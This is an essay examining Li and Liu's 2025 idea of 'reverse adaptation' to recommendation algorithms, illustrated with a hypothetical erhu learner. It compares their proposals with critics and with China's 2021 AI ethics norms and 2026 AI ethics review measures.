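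Li and his doctoral student Liu Mengdi take up this problem in their 2025 paper on "reverse adaptation" (反向适应). The National Social Science Fund financed the paper through major project 17ZDA023, on ethical constraint mechanisms for exploiting the value of information in a big-data environment. By then Li's subjects included algorithms as well as data, as reflected in the title of a volume he edited, *数据伦理与算法伦理* ("Data Ethics and Algorithm Ethics").

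Li and Liu argue in their abstract that as algorithms become more personal and convenient and give people specific guidance on what to do, they obscure people's original wishes and choices and weaken the vitality of culture. In their account, people then live in a fragmented reality and adapt to the technology without noticing, until they forget how human beings ought to be. They willingly let algorithms remake them, and eventually they can't connect with one another.

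Suppose a retired teacher in Changsha installs a video app to learn the erhu, a two-stringed fiddle. At first the app recommends lessons at her level, which helps her. But the company ranks videos by how long people watch, and lessons are slow. Soon she sees more clips of virtuosos, then clips of virtuosos quarrelling, and she watches them. She would still like to play, but that wish now has little effect on how she spends the evening. The musicians who post lessons learn that viewers leave after a few seconds, so they cut their teaching into half-minute tricks and stop teaching regional styles that take an hour to explain.

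A year later she says she never really wanted to play and that clips are how she enjoys music. This is the reverse adaptation. She got the app for one purpose and has given that up for another that the app serves more easily. She has also stopped going to the park where amateurs play together. Others have stopped too, and those who still come know different fragments from different feeds, so there are few tunes that everyone can play.

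The last step is the weakest because Li and Liu call the loss of connection inevitable, when the same feed might have shown her an ensemble two streets away. They need only claim that a company that profits from watching has no particular reason to send her there.

Both of the paper's key terms have precedents, though the abstract mentions none. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, used "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) for the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. He was thinking mostly of large technical systems, such as a utility that stimulates demand to keep its plant running. Li and Liu apply the idea to individual habits, which are harder to observe than a utility's efforts to stimulate demand, because a historian can look up the utility's advertising budget.

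"Harmonious resonance" (和谐共鸣), the good life that Li and Liu recommend, recalls the work of the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa. For Rosa, resonance is a relation in which a person and some part of the world affect and change each other, and nobody can produce it on demand. The teacher might find it in the park, where the others' playing changes hers and the tune is hard to master. But Rosa distinguishes resonance from harmony, because resonance needs something that answers in its own voice and may disagree. A feed that gives her only what she already likes is harmonious but not resonant in this sense. If Li and Liu mean what Rosa means, "harmonious" is a poor choice of word.

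### How anyone could tell

Part of the argument is a moral claim about how people should live, which no experiment will settle. But whether people's wishes shift towards what algorithms supply, and whether people notice, are factual questions, and the abstract contains no data on either.

However, people change their minds anyway. The teacher might have tired of the erhu without any app, and her wish to play perhaps came from a television programme. Few wishes are "original" in the sense of having no outside cause. A more workable test is whether she would accept the change if she knew how it came about.

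A researcher could ask several thousand new users what they want from an app, give half of them a ranked feed and the other half a plain list of posts from accounts they chose, and ask again six months later. If reverse adaptation is real, wishes in the first group should have moved further than those in the second towards whatever the feed offers most readily, and few people should mention the feed as the reason. If wishes in both groups change equally, the cause is an ordinary change of taste. People with the feed might also watch more clips but still say they would rather be practising. That would be a bad habit rather than reverse adaptation, because they would still know what they had wanted.

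Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 American election, they replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Feeds clearly affect what people do, but this result is some evidence against the idea that they quickly change what people think. However, three months is short, and party loyalty is probably harder to change than a personal plan such as learning the fiddle.

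Without evidence of this sort, Li and Liu's argument risks being impossible to refute, because they could treat the teacher's unhappiness as proof that the algorithm has harmed her and her happiness as proof that she has adapted without knowing it. Their appeal to the "essential existence" of human beings makes this worse. Someone has to define that essence, and a philosopher who overrules a contented user is close to the paternalism that Li and Tang condemned in 2000.

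### Who can change the feed

The remedy in the 2025 paper is an ethical attitude in which people reflect on reverse adaptation, go beyond it, and aim at a life of harmonious resonance. The teacher can do some of this by noticing what has happened, deleting the app and going back to the park. But neither she nor the musicians can change the ranking rule. A musician who goes back to hour-long lessons while the others post tricks will lose the audience.

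Other Chinese writers emphasise institutions. Wen Chengwei and Wang Yangpeng (2025), in *现代性视角下“数据宰制”的解析与消解*, analyse "data domination", in which people come to depend on data technology and it begins to control how they live. They share Li's humanism but say it must be combined with institutional limits on the power that data gives. Yang Jian (2022), in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构*, argues that AI has changed who dominates whom in a democratic relationship, so technology companies and governments have a duty to win back public trust. He rejects the defence that the change is harmless because its results are good, which he thinks is factually false and would not justify the change even if it were true.

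Wang Wenjing and Hong Xiaonan (2024), who also work at Dalian University of Technology, come closest to Li and Liu's diagnosis in *无关系、无意义、无权利*. They start from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's account of alienation as a "relation of relationlessness", which Rosa also uses. They argue that surveillance cuts people off from the data that is supposed to represent them, that relations through data replace social life, and that the power of data narrows what people can become. Their remedy, though, is to settle who owns data and build a digital commons. For the teacher, a commons might mean a public library of lessons that nobody ranks by viewing time.

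Chen Yongyuan (2025) goes further in *数字时代人的现代化困境及破解路径*, proposing shared ownership of the digital means of production and democratic control over how people work under algorithms. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* proposes "small dataism" to counter corporate giants' demand for data. It would operate below the national level and preserve as much cultural diversity as possible. This addresses Li and Liu's worry about culture, and the Hunan fiddlers, more directly than an attitude does.

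In the neighbouring field of news, Lin Aijun and Chen Yixin (2020), in *智媒传播中信息价值开发的伦理风险及综合治理*, combine rules on the use of information with "responsible innovation" by algorithm developers and "constructive journalism" to restore trust. This combination is closer to the "mechanisms of ethical constraint" in the title of Li's project than anything in the 2025 abstract. An attitude still has some use, since people who have forgotten what they wanted will not demand a library of lessons. It would do more good among the engineers who choose the ranking rule, where it becomes part of design ethics. But asking users to reflect is a weak remedy on its own when a platform earns its money from the time they spend watching.

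### Defects that come before ethics

Xu Meng (2026) objects that most Chinese work on algorithms starts with ethics and then turns to technology, with scholars condemning a bad outcome and then asking engineers to remove its cause. One of Xu's examples is a 2025 paper by Li and Zhang Xiaoyan (张晓燕), who sort types of algorithmic injustice and propose a way of governing each. Xu grants that this approach is reasonable but thinks it reverses cause and effect, because the inherent defects of machine learning are "pre-ethical".

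Xu has a technical explanation for each of the three.

- Dependence on data: a model needs enough data, of good quality, with the same distribution as the cases it will meet. A driving system that has trained only on motorways will do badly in a city.
- Bias: to sort anything, an algorithm has to give some features more weight than others, and without assumptions it could predict nothing.
- Opacity: even if a company published all its code, most people, and often its own engineers, could not say why the model reached a particular decision.

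Nobody can currently remove these through engineering, so Xu would direct ethics at their consequences. Xu considers the Dutch scholar Scott Robbins's "envelopment" the most promising method. It means restricting where a system operates and its inputs and outputs.

Xu has found a weakness in how the rights-based programme handles opacity. Publishing the ranking code would not help the teacher in Changsha, and a right to switch the ranking off would be more useful to her than a right to inspect it.

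Li could reply that Xu's list mixes facts about statistics with decisions that people make. Xu includes trade secrets among the ethically neutral causes of opacity, but a company chooses to keep a secret, and may owe an explanation to someone who was refused a loan by its system. Xu also traces some bias to the developers' own preferences. Developers of a feed must assume something about what its users want, but nothing in machine learning requires them to assume that users want whatever they watch longest.

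Dependence on data gives engineers a constant reason to seek more of it, which makes dataism attractive even to people who have never heard the word. Collecting data for a technical reason can still be wrong. The rights Li defends are most useful here, because they limit what a developer may take even when more data would improve the model.

The objection doesn't apply to reverse adaptation, because reverse adaptation isn't a defect in Xu's sense. A feed with ample data, no unfair bias and a clear explanation beside every video would predict the teacher's evening viewing better than the present one does, and she would probably adapt to it sooner. Envelopment could still help. For example, the app might offer only lessons from musicians she has chosen, and stop after one. Engineers could build that today without solving any of Xu's three problems, but the company would have to accept that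 she watches less.

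## Ethical governance of AI in China: Li's proposals and the official rules

A video company has little reason to accept lower viewing figures unless an authority requires it to. In China, that pressure can come from ethical governance (伦理治理), the use of principles, review committees, training and professional norms to steer a technology, alongside law or ahead of it. Li has worked on parts of this subject in his 2022 project for Liaoning and his article with Zhang Xiaoyan on algorithmic injustice. But no general plan for governing AI has been found under his own name, nor has any document linking him to the national rules. The table is therefore inferred from positions he and his co-authors took on other questions.

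| Work | Who would act | By what means | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Li (2000) | governments, companies, individuals | technology, law and ethical principles | throughout |
| Li on dataism (2018) | whoever collects data | respect for people's rights over their data | when collecting and sharing data |
| Li and Sun (2018) | mainly developers | moral algorithms and duties of design | mostly before release |
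| Li and Liu (2025) | mainly users | reflection on how algorithms have changed their wishes | during use |

Apart from the appeal to governments in 2000, the proposals in the table don't make anyone responsible for checking another party's work, so a developer who neglects a duty of design would answer mainly to their own conscience. The official rules have gradually added such checks.

### From principles to procedure

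The national committee on AI governance published the norms on 25 September 2021. They set six basic requirements: to improve human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise people's ethical literacy. They also set 18 specific requirements for four kinds of activity: management, research, supply and use. Management includes making policy and standards, allocating resources and supervising. Research includes product development, and supply runs from production to sales. Use includes buying and operating AI products, so the norms apply to ordinary users as well as officials.

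Some of the norms' details are stronger than the headings suggest. People may choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system from running. The norms also make humans ultimately responsible, which settles by decree the philosophers' dispute about whether a machine could be. But the committee issued the norms as ethical guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

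In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other departments followed with a draft procedure for comment, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, explained the draft that October in a newspaper article, *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (Zhu 2025). Under article 9, as Zhu quotes it, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies were responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those "with the conditions" were to set up an ethics committee. Article 15 listed five things for reviewers to examine: fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and the qualifications of staff.

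The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, took effect on 20 March 2026, the day it was issued. It is binding, though still a trial version. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ten government departments issued it jointly.

Article 9 no longer contains the phrase about conditions, but it doesn't require every institution to have a committee, because it refers back to the general rules on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). Under those rules, an institution working on AI must have a committee if its research involves an ethically sensitive field, and others may decide according to their circumstances. The requirement now depends on an institution's work rather than its resources. This is an improvement, since a small company can build a dangerous system.

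Article 15 now has six headings. Human welfare and privacy are new, and staff qualifications have moved under traceable responsibility. The change to the rule on keeping logs is less welcome. The draft would have required records good enough to locate the faulty step when something went wrong and to determine who was responsible. The final measures still require every stage to be traceable, and they require "sufficient" rather than "relevant" information, but they no longer mention determining who was responsible. In the case of the driverless car, an investigator could still find out which component failed, but whether the log would also include the name of the manager who approved it now depends on how reviewers interpret "sufficient".

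### A feed goes before the committee

If the company behind the erhu player's video app wants to build a new ranking model, it must first decide whether the measures apply to the project. They cover research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Somebody worried about the teacher would have to rely on dignity, which is not on the corresponding list in the 2023 rules.

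If the project is covered, its leader sends the committee a plan that describes the algorithm, data sources, intended users and expected product. The leader also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to respect research ethics. At least five committee members meet, and between them they must have backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

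An institution without a capable committee can use an outside service centre. Small firms will probably depend on these centres, and the government promises them extra support. 中国电子报 ("China Electronics News") says the measures are meant to address a shortage of technical tools and clear standards, and to lower the cost of compliance.

The company has two ways to get a lighter review, one of which applies when the risk is no greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. Two committee members can then review the application, but any doubt, disagreement or negative opinion sends it to a full meeting. A company would naturally argue that watching videos carries only an ordinary risk.

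The other way concerns a second review by outside experts. 中国电子报 lists three kinds of project that need one:

- systems that join human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

A driverless car seems to belong in the third group, and a large video feed could well belong in the second. But article 26 lets a project skip the expert review if it already falls under registration, filing or licensing rules that include ethical requirements, and it mentions recommendation algorithms by name. The exemption avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that outside experts might never review the feed's ethics, leaving any such review to the officials who handle the filing.

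### Where Li and the rules agree

Li's proposals and the official rules agree most closely on the machine itself, the subject of Li and Sun's moral algorithms. Under Article 15, reviewers examine whether a model can withstand extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether its makers have taken steps against bias. Neither Article 15 nor Li and Sun's definition ranks lives, so a car company can pass the review without deciding whether its cars should put passengers or pedestrians first.

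The measures also turn much of design ethics, which Li and Sun describe as a field of study, into a routine procedure run by a committee with a quorum, a deadline and the power to refuse. Article 15 mentions "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a term that fits, for example, a delivery platform that keeps shortening the time its riders have for each trip. The principles of data ethics do not capture the riders' complaint well, because it is about working conditions and the platform may have obtained all its data properly.

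This overlap does not show that officials borrowed anything from Li. Human welfare, fairness and privacy appear in ethical codes worldwide, and people who start from the same codes often produce similar lists of principles.

The official rules match Li's proposals less closely on data. The 2021 norms call for respect for people's right to know about and consent to the use of their information. The privacy heading in the 2026 measures covers whether the institution protects private data effectively. A company could store and encrypt medical records perfectly even if it should never have collected them. Reviewers would see where the data came from, because the application must describe how the company obtained them, and China's data laws still apply. But Li puts the patient's right to know and consent before data security, and a reviewer who followed only the privacy heading might never consider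 that right.

The measures also list dignity next to public order without ranking them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the draft, says its purpose is to confirm that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A rights-based ethics has to allow for cases in which a person's claim over data conflicts with that order. Neither the measures nor Li's published positions give a rule for such cases.

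### What the review would miss

Reverse adaptation is the clearest case of a problem that Li wants addressed and the rules leave out. The norms give the teacher the right to leave the app whenever she likes, but Li and Liu's complaint was that she doesn't want to leave. None of the six headings in article 15 deals with whether a product changes what its users want. The closest is whether the research goal contributes to human welfare, and a company could answer that with a survey showing that viewers are satisfied.

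Officials have noticed related problems. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence, along with algorithmic discrimination, among the risks that prompted the trial of the new system. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology raises a concern closer to Li and Liu's. In an interview with Wang Meihua (2026) for *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, Wei warns that people are getting used to leaving judgement and choice to machines and may lose the ability to think critically.

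In the same article, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University says that China's rules on recommendation algorithms already forbid platforms from catering entirely to users' preferences. Platforms must show users some random content, and sometimes opposing views. Liang expects this to help in the short term, but thinks only education in judgement will make people independent in the long term, and wants schools to teach more philosophy and ethics. This proposal supports Li and Liu's appeal to reflection and adds what it lacks, someone responsible for bringing that reflection about. Teaching these subjects in school does little for a woman who left decades ago, and the random content may be more useful to her if it includes an erhu lesson.

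Zhu would extend ethical norms to individual users, since someone may become addicted to an AI system or use one to "revive" a dead relative. Zhu suggests starting with education and gently introducing rules where people already agree about what is right. Few people agree about how much video is too much, so rules on that would take a long time under this plan.

Timing is a further difficulty. Ma Jie, in *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, argues that ethics review is static while technology keeps changing. Ma proposes using reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting particular judgements, general principles and background theories until they fit together. The measures partly address this by requiring project leaders to report changes in risk and committees to check again. But these checks only track changes in the project. The teacher's app can stay the same for a year while she changes, and a committee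 would find out only if somebody had asked her at the start what she wanted. That question could easily be added to the application.

### Does ethics need the law?

Wang Shao argues that ethical governance cannot close its own gaps and has to be aligned with law. The new measures support this argument because they have no penalties of their own. For violations, article 32 refers to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and to other relevant rules. Sanctions therefore seem most likely where the conduct is already illegal. A company that leaked the teacher's viewing history could expect a sanction, but it is hard to see what it would be penalized for if it ranked videos lawfully and she forgot about the erhu.

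Wang's argument affects the parts of Li's work differently. Rights over data need courts and regulators to enforce them, so the alignment should help Li's data ethics. The attitude that Li and Liu recommend is harder to put into a statute. A law can't make people reflect on what they want, although it can require a switch that turns the ranking off.

There is also a case for putting ethics before legislation. Liang favours "small steps, quickly taken", with guidelines and judicial interpretations issued before full legislation, because the technology may have changed by the time a law is complete. Zhu prefers the Chinese approach to the European Union's AI Act because it lets law and ethics support each other, whereas the Act, in Zhu's reading, puts law above ethics and includes no ethics review. Starting with ethics is plausible for new risks, but until legislation follows, the only check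 on a company is an ethics committee, which is usually the company's own.

Yang Jin and Du Yanyong analyse ethics-washing, which means making ethical commitments that are insincere or empty. Li's vocabulary is easy to misuse in this way. Any manufacturer can advertise a "good chip" or call its algorithm "morally acceptable". The appeal to users is even easier to misuse. A platform could show the teacher a message every hour inviting her to think about her habits, leave the ranking unchanged, and present the message as evidence of its concern.

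The measures make some of this harder by requiring logs, a risk assessment and yearly reports to a government platform, which take more work than signing a promise and leave evidence. Institutions must also protect their committee's independence and give it staff, offices and money. The measures don't explain how institutions could protect that independence when the members may be colleagues of the people they review.

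Outside centres have a similar weakness. Article 11 stops a centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project. It doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on an application and then reviewing that application, and a centre that gets a reputation for refusing may lose customers. The measures also don't require anyone to publish decisions, so the public could not tell a careful committee from one that met all its deadlines by approving every application within 30 days.

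Publishing refusals would therefore do more against ethics-washing than adding another principle. The pilot programme, which began in May 2026 in provinces with national zones for AI innovation, is an opportunity to do this. In August, the Beijing News (2026) reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* that the ministry was organising reviews in several cities. Each city could publish the number of projects its committees had refused or sent back, with a sentence on the reason for each.
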